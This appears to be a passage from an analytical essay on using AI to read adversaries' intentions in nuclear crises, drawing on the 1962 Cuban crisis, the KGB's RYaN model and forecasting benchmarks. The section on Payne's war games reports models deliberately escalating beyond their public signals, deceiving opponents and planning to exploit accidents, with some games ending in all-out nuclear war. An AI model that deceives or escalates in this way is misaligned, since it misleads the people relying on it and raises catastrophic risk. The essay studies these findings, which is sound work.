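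Wheeler had earlier worked with Ken Booth on what they called *security dilemma sensibility*, the ability to see that an opponent may be acting out of fear and that one's own actions may have caused it. Leaders under pressure find this difficult because they know their own intentions are defensive. Software could routinely set out the other side's view. On 27 October, it might have listed what Moscow could see: American forces gathering for an invasion, bombers on alert, and an American U-2 that had strayed over Soviet territory that day. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

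This is a safer question for a simulation than "What will Khrushchev do?" Khrushchev, a hard-line rival and a general in Cuba would all have seen the same American preparations, so the answer depends less on which of them was in charge. The question also concerns something Kennedy controlled. He could order pilots to stay away from Soviet airspace without knowing who had written the second letter.

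Seeing an opponent's fear does not establish that fear is its motive, however. An expansionist government would also dislike having bombers on alert near its borders, and might exaggerate its alarm to win concessions. A brief that presents only a frightened opponent commits to one reading, just as Team B did. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a future system in which many specialized models would work together, one modeling the adversary's perceptions while others analyzed escalation or ways to end a war. In such a system, the model of the adversary would need at least two versions, one representing a frightened government and the other an ambitious one.

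### The advocates' brief for 27 October 1962

A brief in this form has to keep each case forceful while reminding the president that its author was assigned to argue it. The cases and simulated reply below are invented for illustration and use only what Washington knew that evening.

> Each advocate received the same evidence and was told to argue for one explanation, so how confident they sound should carry no weight. Three advocates explain why the terms changed. The first argues that **Khrushchev is bargaining**. He has now said clearly that he will remove the missiles, which he did not do yesterday, and he is asking for a trade for the missiles in Turkey because Western newspapers have been discussing one. If we answer his first letter, he can still accept and tell his people that he saved Cuba. This advocate has most trouble explaining why he made the larger demand publicly. The second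 argues that **colleagues have overruled Khrushchev**. Yesterday's letter was personal and emotional, and he seems to have sent it without clearing it with anyone, while today's is formal and asks for more. If others now control policy, his promises may be worth nothing. The hardest fact to explain here is that men who wanted a confrontation have offered us a deal. The third argues that **Moscow is stalling**. Work on the missile sites continues, and consulting NATO about Turkey will take days, by which time more missiles will be ready. But if we accept the public offer at once, Moscow will have to keep it or look dishonest. Two more advocates explain who shot down the U-2. One argues that **Moscow ordered it**, because earlier flights over Cuba returned safely and this one was lost on the day the terms became harsher. However, the attack makes the trade Moscow has just proposed harder to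 get. The other argues that **Soviet officers in Cuba decided alone**, because they had minutes to act, messages to Moscow are slow, and they may have believed the plane was photographing targets for an invasion. However, Soviet forces normally keep tight control over such weapons. A simulated Khrushchev, asked how an air strike on Monday would look to him, replied, "You will have killed Soviet soldiers while my offer was on your desk. Do not suppose that I could explain that to my generals." The first sentence follows from his letters and the presence of Soviet crews at the sites, but the second has no source. The simulation also assumes that he is in control, which the second advocate disputes. The advocates agree that a private message to Khrushchev tonight would help to show which explanation of the letters is right, and that a reprisal against the missile site would punish Moscow's decision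 only if Moscow made it.

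## The view that AI should not judge intentions

The simulated Khrushchev's reply in the advocates' brief is an AI's guess about the real Khrushchev's motives. Some researchers would not show leaders such guesses at all, however carefully the software labels them. They would limit AI to finding, counting, translating and comparing, and leave people to work out what an opponent wants.

A policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examines how AI failures could cause escalation. It advises armed forces to apply AI to narrow questions that suit it, to reserve for people "problems such as interpreting an adversary's intent", and to consider ruling AI out of some areas entirely. CSET argues that commanders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about an opponent, but relying on it adds a new uncertainty about whether the system has failed. A badly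 trained system, or one given the wrong kind of problem, can feed false information into a decision and lead a government to escalate without meaning to.

### Why intent is a hard question for a machine

CSET has in mind narrow tasks such as finding the warhead bunkers in the photographs of Cuba, which American analysts failed to do in 1962. A developer could train a system on thousands of labeled photographs of warhead stores and measure how often it was right, and an analyst could check its answer by looking at the photograph again. Developers and analysts could not do the same for judgments about motives, because crises are few and unlike one another, and an adversary's actual motives become known slowly, if at all.

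A later report, CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, contrasts predictions based on physical laws with predictions about people. A computer can work out where a missile will land because the laws of motion are known. But no system can remove all the uncertainty from the question "What will the enemy do?", and commanders have neither accurate models of human behavior nor direct observations of it.

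Unlike missiles, people also react to being predicted. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. A government that knew that its rival's software treated evacuations as a sign of war could stage an evacuation as a bluff, or attack without evacuating anyone.

Better models may not remove the danger. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) argues that the sophistication that reduces an AI's routine errors also makes it better at misleading convincingly. An official who has seen a system give a hundred right answers has less reason to check the next one.

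### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguish prediction from judgment. Prediction, as they define it, is "the process of filling in missing information" from the available data, and judgment is deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. They argue that human judgment becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier, much as demand for butter rises when bread gets cheaper. They sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgment is.

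| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines can take over, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

This seems to support CSET's rule, but only if "judgment" has its everyday meaning. Under Goldfarb and Lindsay's definition, an adviser who said whether Khrushchev's colleagues had overruled him was making a prediction, because the answer supplied missing information. Kennedy exercised judgment in deciding how much damage to NATO he would accept to lower the risk of war. The distinction gives a good reason to leave decisions like Kennedy's to people, but it does not by itself give a reason to leave them the question about Khrushchev.

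The argument for reserving judgments of intent for humans therefore depends on the shortage of data, which Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, also regard as typical of war. But human analysts have the same few crises to learn from. In 2020 the leading machine prediction systems had each learned one task from many examples. Language models have since learned from histories, memoirs and released archives, and can argue from a single precedent, as an analyst does. Neither they nor human analysts yet have a large, reliable record of what leaders privately wanted.

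### Synthetic foresight

A broader argument is that AI-generated scenarios can distort leaders' thinking even when nobody relies on a particular answer. Planners distinguish forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, from foresight, which imagines possible events so that people can prepare for them. A war game about a nuclear exchange is foresight, and its players know that it isn't a prediction. Generative AI can produce such scenarios continuously, with percentages, maps and missile tracks, and an official under pressure may mistake an imagined future for a forecast. Critics call this *synthetic foresight* and expect it to do harm in three ways.

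The first concern is that if a system keeps producing scenarios in which China answers American naval movements with nuclear weapons, planners may come to regard such extreme escalation as an ordinary contingency and write it into doctrine. Part of this is supported by evidence from war games, in which language models have repeatedly escalated, sometimes when neutrality was the sensible course. One likely reason is that authors write far more about wars than about crises that did not lead to war. But the claim that reading such scenarios leads planners to treat escalation as ordinary is an inference from general research on bias, and the Chinese example is hypothetical.

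The second is that a system wrongly attributes hostile intent and makes the error look certain. In 2025 Iran retaliated for American strikes by attacking an American base in Qatar in a way meant to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognized the restraint. Critics argue that a model might have classified the attack simply as aggression. This mistake is hypothetical, since the critics do not report testing a system on the episode. Their claim that people would believe such a classification has better support, because researchers have found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, in aviation and medicine.

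The third is that the simulations begin to shape what both sides do. The support for this is almost entirely fictional. In a scenario set in 2028, an American system gives an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours, and American commanders disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system then gives a 91% chance of an American strike, China mobilizes its missile brigades, and the American system raises its estimate to 95%. In a companion story set in 2029, Indian and Pakistani systems set off each other's alarms over fuel convoys that fit an annual exercise. The author wrote both with help from language models, partly to see how the models portray a crisis, so they are not evidence of how real officers behave. In Chivvis and Kavanagh's Taiwan exercise, real experts slowed down to question the machine.

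The last step of the 2028 story still contains an error that a real system could make. The fictional system counted China's reaction to American movements as fresh evidence of Chinese aims. It raised its estimate that China was planning a strike from 82% to 95%, which would be justified only if China were about four times as likely to mobilize with such a plan as without one. But American forces had just dispersed, so China would probably have mobilized even without a plan to strike. If the chance of mobilization was 95% with a plan and 90% without one, the estimate should have risen only to 83%.

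### The Soviet RYaN program

The nearest historical precedent is RYaN, a program the KGB ran during the 1980s to detect preparations for an American first strike. Its name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The program consisted of a computer model and a worldwide effort by intelligence officers to collect information. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described both in its 1990 review of the war scare, using secret reporting that is still partly censored.

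According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labor, natural resources and currency reserves. The software combined all this into a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The Politburo reportedly received the results every month.

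| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet Union's calculated position in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would warn that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The score measured relative strength. KGB analysts treated it as a warning of attack only because they assumed that the United States might be inclined to strike first if it gained decisive superiority. If Soviet power had stayed the same while American power grew by an eighth, the score would have fallen from 45 to 40 even if American intentions had not changed. The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

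The same premise determined what KGB officers looked for. In February 1983 headquarters instructed its stations in NATO countries to watch for preparations for a nuclear attack, and said NATO's nuclear consultations were probably one stage of those preparations. But frightened allies would also consult one another, so the consultations were poor evidence of a plan to attack. Stations had to report every two weeks even if they had learned nothing. In London, none of the political officers working on the task believed an attack was near, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy the demand.

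*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, draws on East German files to describe a catalog of 292 indicators, which included activity in the White House parking lot. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, explains that the KGB and its East German partner had no agents with access to American war decisions, so they relied on things they could see and count. Some indicators, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, mirrored the Warsaw Pact's own preparations for war. If each of the 292 had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight, about 15 would appear even with no attack coming. Fischer could not find in the files how many indicators had to appear together to signal war.

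There are good reasons to be cautious about this precedent. Fischer found no sign that the services had given their indicators numerical weights, and he found references to software problems they apparently never solved. These findings are hard to reconcile with a working model of 40,000 weighted elements, although the files deal mainly with the catalog and the KGB's model may have been separate. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) concludes that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during the Able Archer exercise of November 1983. Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman who launched the program, accepted its premise only with qualifications. Miles quotes him telling the East German security minister in July 1981 that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war".

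The evidence falls well short of showing that a computer nearly started a war. The board could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo, and it found no evidence connecting the model to military plans. The board also quoted a 1988 American estimate that the model's results may have added to the alarm at KGB headquarters.

RYaN is more useful as a warning about how to write CSET's rule. A ban on machine judgments of intent might have allowed the model, because it measured power. People had already judged intent when they decided what a score of 40 meant. An effective rule would have to cover the thresholds that people attach to a score, and require them to consider what the score would mean if their premise about the opponent were false.

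### Who would judge instead

The most common reply to the proposal is that people who judge intentions without AI are biased too. KGB officers chose RYaN's premise, and American analysts dismissed Soviet fear in 1984 without help from software. Excluding AI removes one source of error but may also remove a check on the others. Which effect is larger depends on how well models judge adversaries' intentions compared with the people they would assist. Accuracy scores do not always reflect the risk that ten offices using the same model will all make the same mistake.

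The proposal also comes late, since CIA analysts already put questions to simulated foreign leaders. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report in *AI Decision Support Systems* that American forces are using such systems in operations, most recently in Iran, and that the language model Claude is reportedly part of one of them, Palantir's Maven Smart System. These uses center on targeting, but a general-purpose model will discuss an enemy commander's motives just as readily. Unless developers make the model refuse such questions, the only safeguard is users choosing not to ask them. An official whose question is refused can still ask a public chatbot, which has none of the secret evidence.

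A defender of the rule could answer that it only has to cover what goes into the brief. Analysts might consult a model in private, as they might read a newspaper column, but could not pass on its reading of the opponent's motives as an assessment. This narrower rule would be easier to enforce, although the model would still influence what the analysts write.

### Can a summary leave out intent?

The most serious objection is that a factual summary can imply a reading of intent without stating one. For example, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that most of the officials it met described Able Archer simply as "a command and control" exercise, and so as clearly no threat to the Warsaw Pact. The description was accurate but left out that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write more generally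 that decision support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". An article published by CSIS, a Washington research organization, likewise says the line between machine prediction and human judgment is likely to blur.

A workable test for a single sentence is whether it would be true no matter what the opponent wanted or who gave the order. If it would, the sentence describes an action.

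| Sentence about 27 October 1962 | Does it pass? |
|---|---|
| "A surface-to-air missile destroyed a U-2 over Cuba." | Yes |
| "The missile came from a site with a Soviet crew." | Yes, though it needs evidence |
| "The Soviets have escalated." | No, because it implies a decision in Moscow to raise the pressure |
| "A Soviet crew has defied its orders." | No, because it implies that Moscow wanted restraint |

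A developer could have software check every line of a draft in this way. Words such as "provocation", "retaliation" and "signal" would usually fail.

The test does not work for the choice of facts. One summary for Kennedy might have reported that Khrushchev had raised his demands, that a missile had destroyed an American plane and that work on the missile sites was continuing. Another might have reported that Khrushchev had offered in his own name to remove the missiles, and that a Soviet official had asked about a settlement with no mention of Turkey. Every sentence in both would pass the test, but the first summary suggests a government preparing to fight and the second suggests one looking for a way out.

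It would help if the software listed all the events in chronological order, including its own side's actions. American officials told the board that they had been unable to match secret American military activity with Soviet moves that might have been responses to it. But a complete list is too long for a leader, so someone has to shorten it. Analysts could name the readings they want to consider and have the software find the facts that bear on each, but the software would then be deciding which facts are relevant to a motive, which is already part of interpreting it.

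Barring AI from judging intentions cannot keep it from influencing how a leader sees an opponent. A narrower rule can still work, under which the software never states a motive, ranks the readings or gives them probabilities, and a named person signs the interpretation. The main benefit is that a leader knows whom to question. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend something similar for targeting, where one individual in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets.

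### The brief for 27 October 1962 without motives

Under this rule, Kennedy would have heard about Soviet motives from Llewellyn Thompson and the other advisers in the room, several of whom linked the second letter to the attack on the U-2. The brief would not have corrected them, but it could have shown that they had no evidence for the link. The example brief below is invented.

> This summary contains no estimate of Soviet motives. It covers American actions as well as Soviet ones.

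| What has happened | What we do not know | Question for the president's advisers |
|---|---|---|
| On Friday our embassy in Moscow received a private letter from Khrushchev. He wrote that if we pledged not to invade Cuba, the need for Soviet military specialists there "would disappear". He did not offer to remove the missiles. | Whether anyone else in Moscow approved the letter | Would a pledge alone be worth offering if he did not mean the missiles? |
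| Alexander Fomin, a Soviet embassy official, asked a journalist whether we would make such a pledge in return for the missiles' withdrawal. | Whether Khrushchev knew of the approach | Is there a more reliable way to put the same question to Moscow? |
| Today Moscow radio broadcast a second letter. Khrushchev offers to remove the weapons we consider offensive if we remove ours from Turkey. | Who drafted it, and who approved it | What would we expect to hear next if Khrushchev chose these terms himself, and what if he did not? |
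| A surface-to-air missile destroyed a U-2 over Cuba and killed Major Anderson. | Who gave the order, what standing orders the crew had, and whether they could have reached Moscow in time | Would we reply differently if Moscow had not ordered it? |
| Another of our U-2s strayed over Soviet territory. Our forces are preparing for a possible air strike and invasion. | What Soviet commanders made of the flight | Which of our movements tomorrow could look like the start of an attack? |

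> No report available tonight connects the second letter with the attack on the U-2. Ambassador Thompson will give his assessment of Soviet motives separately and under his own name.

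## How well current models read adversaries

If models judge intentions well, the case for keeping AI out of those judgments weakens. If their probabilities are also calibrated, a leader may need only one estimate from them. Researchers now have good evidence on how well models forecast events, including what governments will do next in a war. They know much less about whether models can tell why a government acted or who gave the order.

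### Models against expert forecasters

In 2025 the best human forecasters were still clearly ahead of the best AI models. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares people's and AI systems' forecasts of future events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published that October, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better).

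By July 2026 that lead had gone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median even on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions often concern one-off events, so they are more like the questions a crisis raises than the rest of ForecastBench, which software generates from data such as share prices and conflict records.

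The human scores in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with human results that are two years old. Good Judgment sells superforecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for the fall of 2026.

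Live tournaments avoid the problem because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score in each season. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
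|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near tie depends on choosing good bots. Results were similar in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete individually. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot led in late August and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people.

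On ordinary forecasting questions, a good AI system is about as accurate as a leading human expert. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the open problem is how far this success extends to other kinds of question, such as conditional ones. Kennedy's choice between a pledge alone and a public trade over Turkey depended on conditional forecasts.

### Forecasting the war with Iran

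The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back the same day. The war began after the leading models' training data ended, so researchers could test them on a real crisis they had not been trained on. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used news coverage and interviews with five people in the region to pick 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers.

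The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Newer models have since overtaken all five. For each question, a model received up to about 120,000 tokens of news articles published before the question's cutoff time. The researchers left in the repetition and conflicting reports that an analyst would find. The model then wrote an analysis and gave a probability. The researchers counted an event as having happened if it occurred by the time they wrote up their results in mid-March, which allowed at least a week for each question.

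Li and colleagues measured the distance between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged these distances and subtracted the average from 1. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.50. This measure rewards forecasters for overstating their certainty, so the last column below adds Brier scores, calculated from the published results for each question.

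| Theme | One of the questions | Average score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | Will gas prices rise sharply now that Qatar has halted production? | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Outbreak of the war | Will Iran retaliate for the first strikes? | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Crossing of thresholds | Will Britain become directly involved? | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Political signaling | Will Iran start to seek a ceasefire or talks? | 0.67 | 0.16 |
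| All 42 questions | | 0.72 | 0.13 |

In every theme, the models did better on both measures than they would have by always answering 50%. Li and colleagues conclude that models are more reliable at tracing economic and logistical effects than at interpreting "ambiguous strategic intent". That conclusion is plausible, but the averages support it better than the individual questions do.

The seven questions in the political theme cover Mojtaba Khamenei's succession after his father, Iran's supreme leader, died in the opening strikes, and Iran's apology to neighboring countries on 6 March.

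| Moment | Question | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | Is the new leadership more likely to escalate than to negotiate? | 0.79 | 0.70, 0.85 |
| Succession | Will the United States and Israel target the new leadership? | 0.86 | 0.70, 0.92 |
| Succession | Will the change of leader set off unrest or protests? | 0.64 | 0.35, 0.85 |
| Apology | Will Iran reduce or stop its attacks on Gulf neighbors? | 0.79 | 0.70, 0.90 |
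| Apology | Will Iran start to seek a ceasefire or talks? | 0.55 | 0.25, 0.80 |
| Apology | Will bodies such as the EU or the UN push for negotiations? | 0.33 | 0.10, 0.85 |
| Apology | Will the fighting become less intense? | 0.77 | 0.60, 0.88 |

The lowest score is for a question about the EU and the UN rather than Iran. Without it, the theme's average would be 0.73, almost the same as for the outbreak of the war. The question about talks is more worrying for anyone who wants a single estimate. The average barely beat 50%, and two of the models gave probabilities 55 percentage points apart after reading the same articles, so a leader using one would have received a very different brief from a leader using the other.

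The models' written reasoning about both moments was sensible. On the succession, they argued that a new leader who takes power under attack has to look strong, and that foreign bombing might quiet protests for a while by rallying people to the flag. On the apology, Claude wrote that no one in Tehran clearly had the authority to negotiate. Gemini pointed out that Iran's decentralized military doctrine let local commanders act independently, so a ceasefire order might not stop them. Most of Kennedy's advisers overlooked that kind of possibility when they discussed the lost U-2.

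It is hard to know how much credit the models deserve for this, because they had access to large amounts of journalism, including regional experts' opinions, and may have been repeating it. None of the 42 questions was about why Iran had apologized or who had approved the apology, so the models could have forecast the next week correctly even with a mistaken account of both.

The models' worst result came from a reasonable-sounding account of Iranian motives. After the attack on the Natanz nuclear site, the researchers asked whether Iran would withdraw from its commitments not to acquire nuclear weapons. The average score was 0.18, meaning the models gave an average 82% chance to a withdrawal that had not happened by mid-March. Gemini's reasoning was that a government facing forced regime change would regard the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a liability. Claude's answer recognized that a formal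 withdrawal would invite immediate escalation, but it too scored only 0.34.

Eleven of the 42 questions are directly about what Iran would do. Their average score is 0.69, compared with 0.73 for the others, but would be 0.75 without the treaty question. On this evidence, models forecast an adversary's moves about as well as they forecast the rest of a war, but they occasionally make a large, confident mistake.

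The models also gave inconsistent forecasts. On 27 February, the day before the attack, GPT-5.4 put the chance of American strikes on Iran at 75%. When asked separately whether Washington might prioritize sanctions or diplomacy over military action, it gave a probability of 60%. Both could happen, since a government can negotiate first and bomb later, but a total of 135% is hard to defend. GPT-5.4 had treated the American military buildup as preparation for war in one answer and as a bargaining tool in the other. A brief that required the probabilities of rival readings to add up to 100% would have exposed the inconsistency.

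The scores may overstate the models' ability. In one published answer, which should have used only news from before Iran retaliated, Claude gave a 95% chance of retaliation and listed Iranian strikes on American bases as having already happened. It also named Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, although Li and colleagues date his succession to 3 March. Later news had evidently got into the articles, perhaps because news sites update a page without changing its date. All 42 questions also concern about a week of one war, so they are far from independent.

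### Changing a forecast when news arrives

In a crisis, a staff would ask a model for new estimates several times a day. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested how models revise their forecasts when news arrives, using a method called EvolveCast. The researchers paired Metaculus questions with news reports that appeared while people were still forecasting, for a total of 1,613 pairs. A model gave a probability before and after seeing the report, and the researchers compared the change with the change in the crowd's forecast.

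The models changed their estimates too little. Their revisions matched the crowd's in direction (up, down or no change) at most 35% of the time, while random guessing would match about 33% of the time. The best model reached 49% when the researchers asked only which way the news should move the forecast. Giving the models more news did not help. When the larger models received the whole series of reports instead of just the latest one, they more often raised their estimates when the crowd's had not changed.

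These models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and much weaker than the systems that now match superforecasters. Small models can also overreact. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found that they treat almost any article on the topic as strong evidence, whoever published it.

Later systems revise their judgments better, though they still have trouble abandoning a first impression. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. AI agents could search the articles published so far and change their forecasts on 330 questions. Scores were low because the agents had to name the answer themselves instead of choosing yes or no. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, ended with 24.8% of its top answers correct.

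The researchers then asked GPT-5.5 each question one day before the event, with all the news up to that point and no earlier forecast to defend. It got 31.2% right. In another experiment, they gave every agent the weakest agent's initial forecasts. The stronger agents improved on these but never fully recovered. By the end, all of them scored worse than an agent that had made no forecasts, even though they received feedback that their scores were negative. Goel and colleagues also saw agents treat their own earlier notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes.

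A simple precaution is to compare an assistant's revised estimate with one from a fresh copy that has not seen its earlier conclusion. Suppose an assistant had concluded from Khrushchev's first letter, on 26 October, that he was ready to settle. After the second letter arrived, the staff could ask it to revise its estimate and also give the whole file to a fresh copy. A large difference between the two answers would suggest that the original assistant had not revised its estimate enough.

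Developers have tried to make the software better at revising its estimates. The forecaster in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps a written summary of the evidence with a probability attached, and rewrites both after each search. It was more accurate than a version in which the model estimated how likely the evidence was under each outcome and the software applied Bayes' rule. This result counts against the kind of matrix described earlier, which has a probability in every cell, although an analyst can see in a matrix which figure to dispute.

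Training can also help. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes agents trained to maintain such a summary. On 229 ForecastBench questions, one agent's average Brier score improved from 0.200 at the start of its research to 0.160 at the end. Most of the gain came early, and the last quarter of the research added little.

### Nuclear crises between models

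Adversaries deceive forecasters on purpose, which news sources don't usually do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how models deal with deception by having them play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with six between each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself.

Every turn had three stages. Each model assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move, and finally announced a move in public and chose its real move in private. The two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or an unauthorized act, and only the side whose move was replaced knew this had happened.

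Payne gave each option a number that the models did not see. Nuclear signaling began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850. All-out war was 1,000. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne considers these predictions generally accurate. But an average can hide the error that matters most, since a model that predicted nine moves perfectly and missed the tenth by 850 points would also have an average error of 85.

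Errors of that kind occurred mostly in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them against other models. When a deadline made defeat certain, it escalated sharply, and it won six of its eight deadline games against them. In one of these, it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on the 19th, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini, its opponent, had just predicted a conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out.

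In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strategic strike. It still forecast only a nuclear threat, and the opponent launched the strike. If a staff had passed on only the forecast, the leader would not have seen the warning. This is a good argument for including the main alternative in the brief.

Claude did what it announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at the middle levels of escalation it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this pattern in their record of earlier turns but did not adapt. GPT-5.2 attributed the gap between Claude's words and actions to "poor self-calibration" and suggested that Claude might be unable to control its escalation. Claude's private reasoning shows that it exceeded its signals deliberately. GPT-5.2 usually kept to its own signals, and it mistook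 Claude's deception for incompetence. Payne calls this projection, and intelligence analysts would call it mirror imaging.

Accidents caused similar confusion. They happened in 86% of the games, and an opponent that saw only the move could not tell whether it was intended. Kennedy's advisers faced the same difficulty with the U-2. Some models planned to exploit this confusion. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent probably now overestimated Gemini's willingness to take risks, and decided to take advantage of that.

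These games are weak evidence about how well models would read human leaders. The models were predicting other models, which had learned from similar text. Payne's instructions also described each leader's personality, so a model that called its opponent erratic may have been repeating its briefing. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story around it. The games do show that a model can describe an opponent well for many turns and then fail when the opponent's incentives change.

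### Why motives are harder to score than events

ForecastBench can score thousands of forecasts because everyone can eventually see whether an event took place. Motives rarely become public. Even with the Presidium notes on Khrushchev's second letter, a judge would be unsure whether "fear" or "ambition" was the right answer.

There are also few suitable cases. Suppose historians could agree on the opponent's main motive in ten past crises, with two possible readings in each. A system that guessed at random would get at least seven right about 17% of the time, so a score of 70% would be weak evidence of skill.

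With old crises, as with the virtual Khrushchev, the model may already have read how events turned out. Telling it to forget the outcome does not solve this, since Li and colleagues cite research showing that models do not reliably reason as if they lacked knowledge they have. A dispute over missiles on an island would also be easy to recognize with the names removed. New crises avoid the problem only until accounts of them enter the next model's training data, which may happen before anyone can establish the adversary's motives.

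A good record of forecasting events doesn't show that a model reads adversaries well either, because different readings can lead to the same forecast. The single-estimate brief for 27 October gave a 30% chance that Khrushchev was in control and would insist on Turkey, and a 20% chance that colleagues had overruled him. On the brief's invented figures, a pledge alone had a 25% chance of success under either reading. If the analyst had the two probabilities the wrong way round, the pledge's overall chance of success would still be 45%, and the chance with a public trade would fall by only one point. Checking those forecasts wouldn't reveal the mistake, but it would matter a good deal to an envoy deciding whom to approach in Moscow.

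### Scoring what each reading predicts

An agency can still test readings indirectly, by scoring the observable events that each one predicts. A workable procedure would have five steps:

1. At the start of a crisis, the system lists the rival readings and gives each a probability.
2. For each reading, it estimates the chance of several events that anyone could observe within days. The events should be ones on which the readings disagree.
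3. The staff store these figures where nobody can change them, together with the policy that their own government is following.
4. When the time is up, someone who has not seen the figures decides which events took place.
5. The staff calculate the system's overall forecast for each event, score it, and compare the result with the scores of human analysts who answered the same questions.

The following example uses the three readings from the matrix for 27 October 1962. The percentages are invented, and the deadline is Monday evening, two days later.

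| Event | If Khrushchev is bargaining | If colleagues have overruled him | If Moscow is stalling | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev makes a new concession in his own name | 60% | 15% | 20% | Yes |
| Soviet forces shoot down another American plane | 10% | 40% | 15% | No |

One version of the matrix was based on the assumption that Moscow had ordered the attack on the U-2. Its probabilities were 21% for "bargaining", 60% for "overruled" and 20% for "stalling", and weighting the columns by them gives a 25% chance of a concession and a 29% chance of a second attack. The other version was based on the assumption that officers in Cuba had acted alone. Its probabilities were 41%, 39% and 20%, which give a 34% chance of a concession and a 23% chance of a second attack. The second version did better, with a Brier score of 0.24 against 0.32 for the first (lower is better), and neither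 score depends on knowing the Kremlin's intentions.

By Bayes' rule, the two outcomes also raise the probability of "bargaining" from 21% to 56% in the first version and from 41% to 76% in the second. Even the staff who had misread the U-2 attack would have ranked the right explanation first by Monday.

The system has to record its predictions in advance, because it is easy to invent flattering figures for a crisis once the outcome is known. Two events are also very weak evidence, so an agency would need to collect predictions from many disputes, including minor ones such as border incidents, naval encounters and stalled negotiations. Twenty disputes a year with five predictions each would give 100 results, though the five from any one dispute would tend to be right or wrong together.

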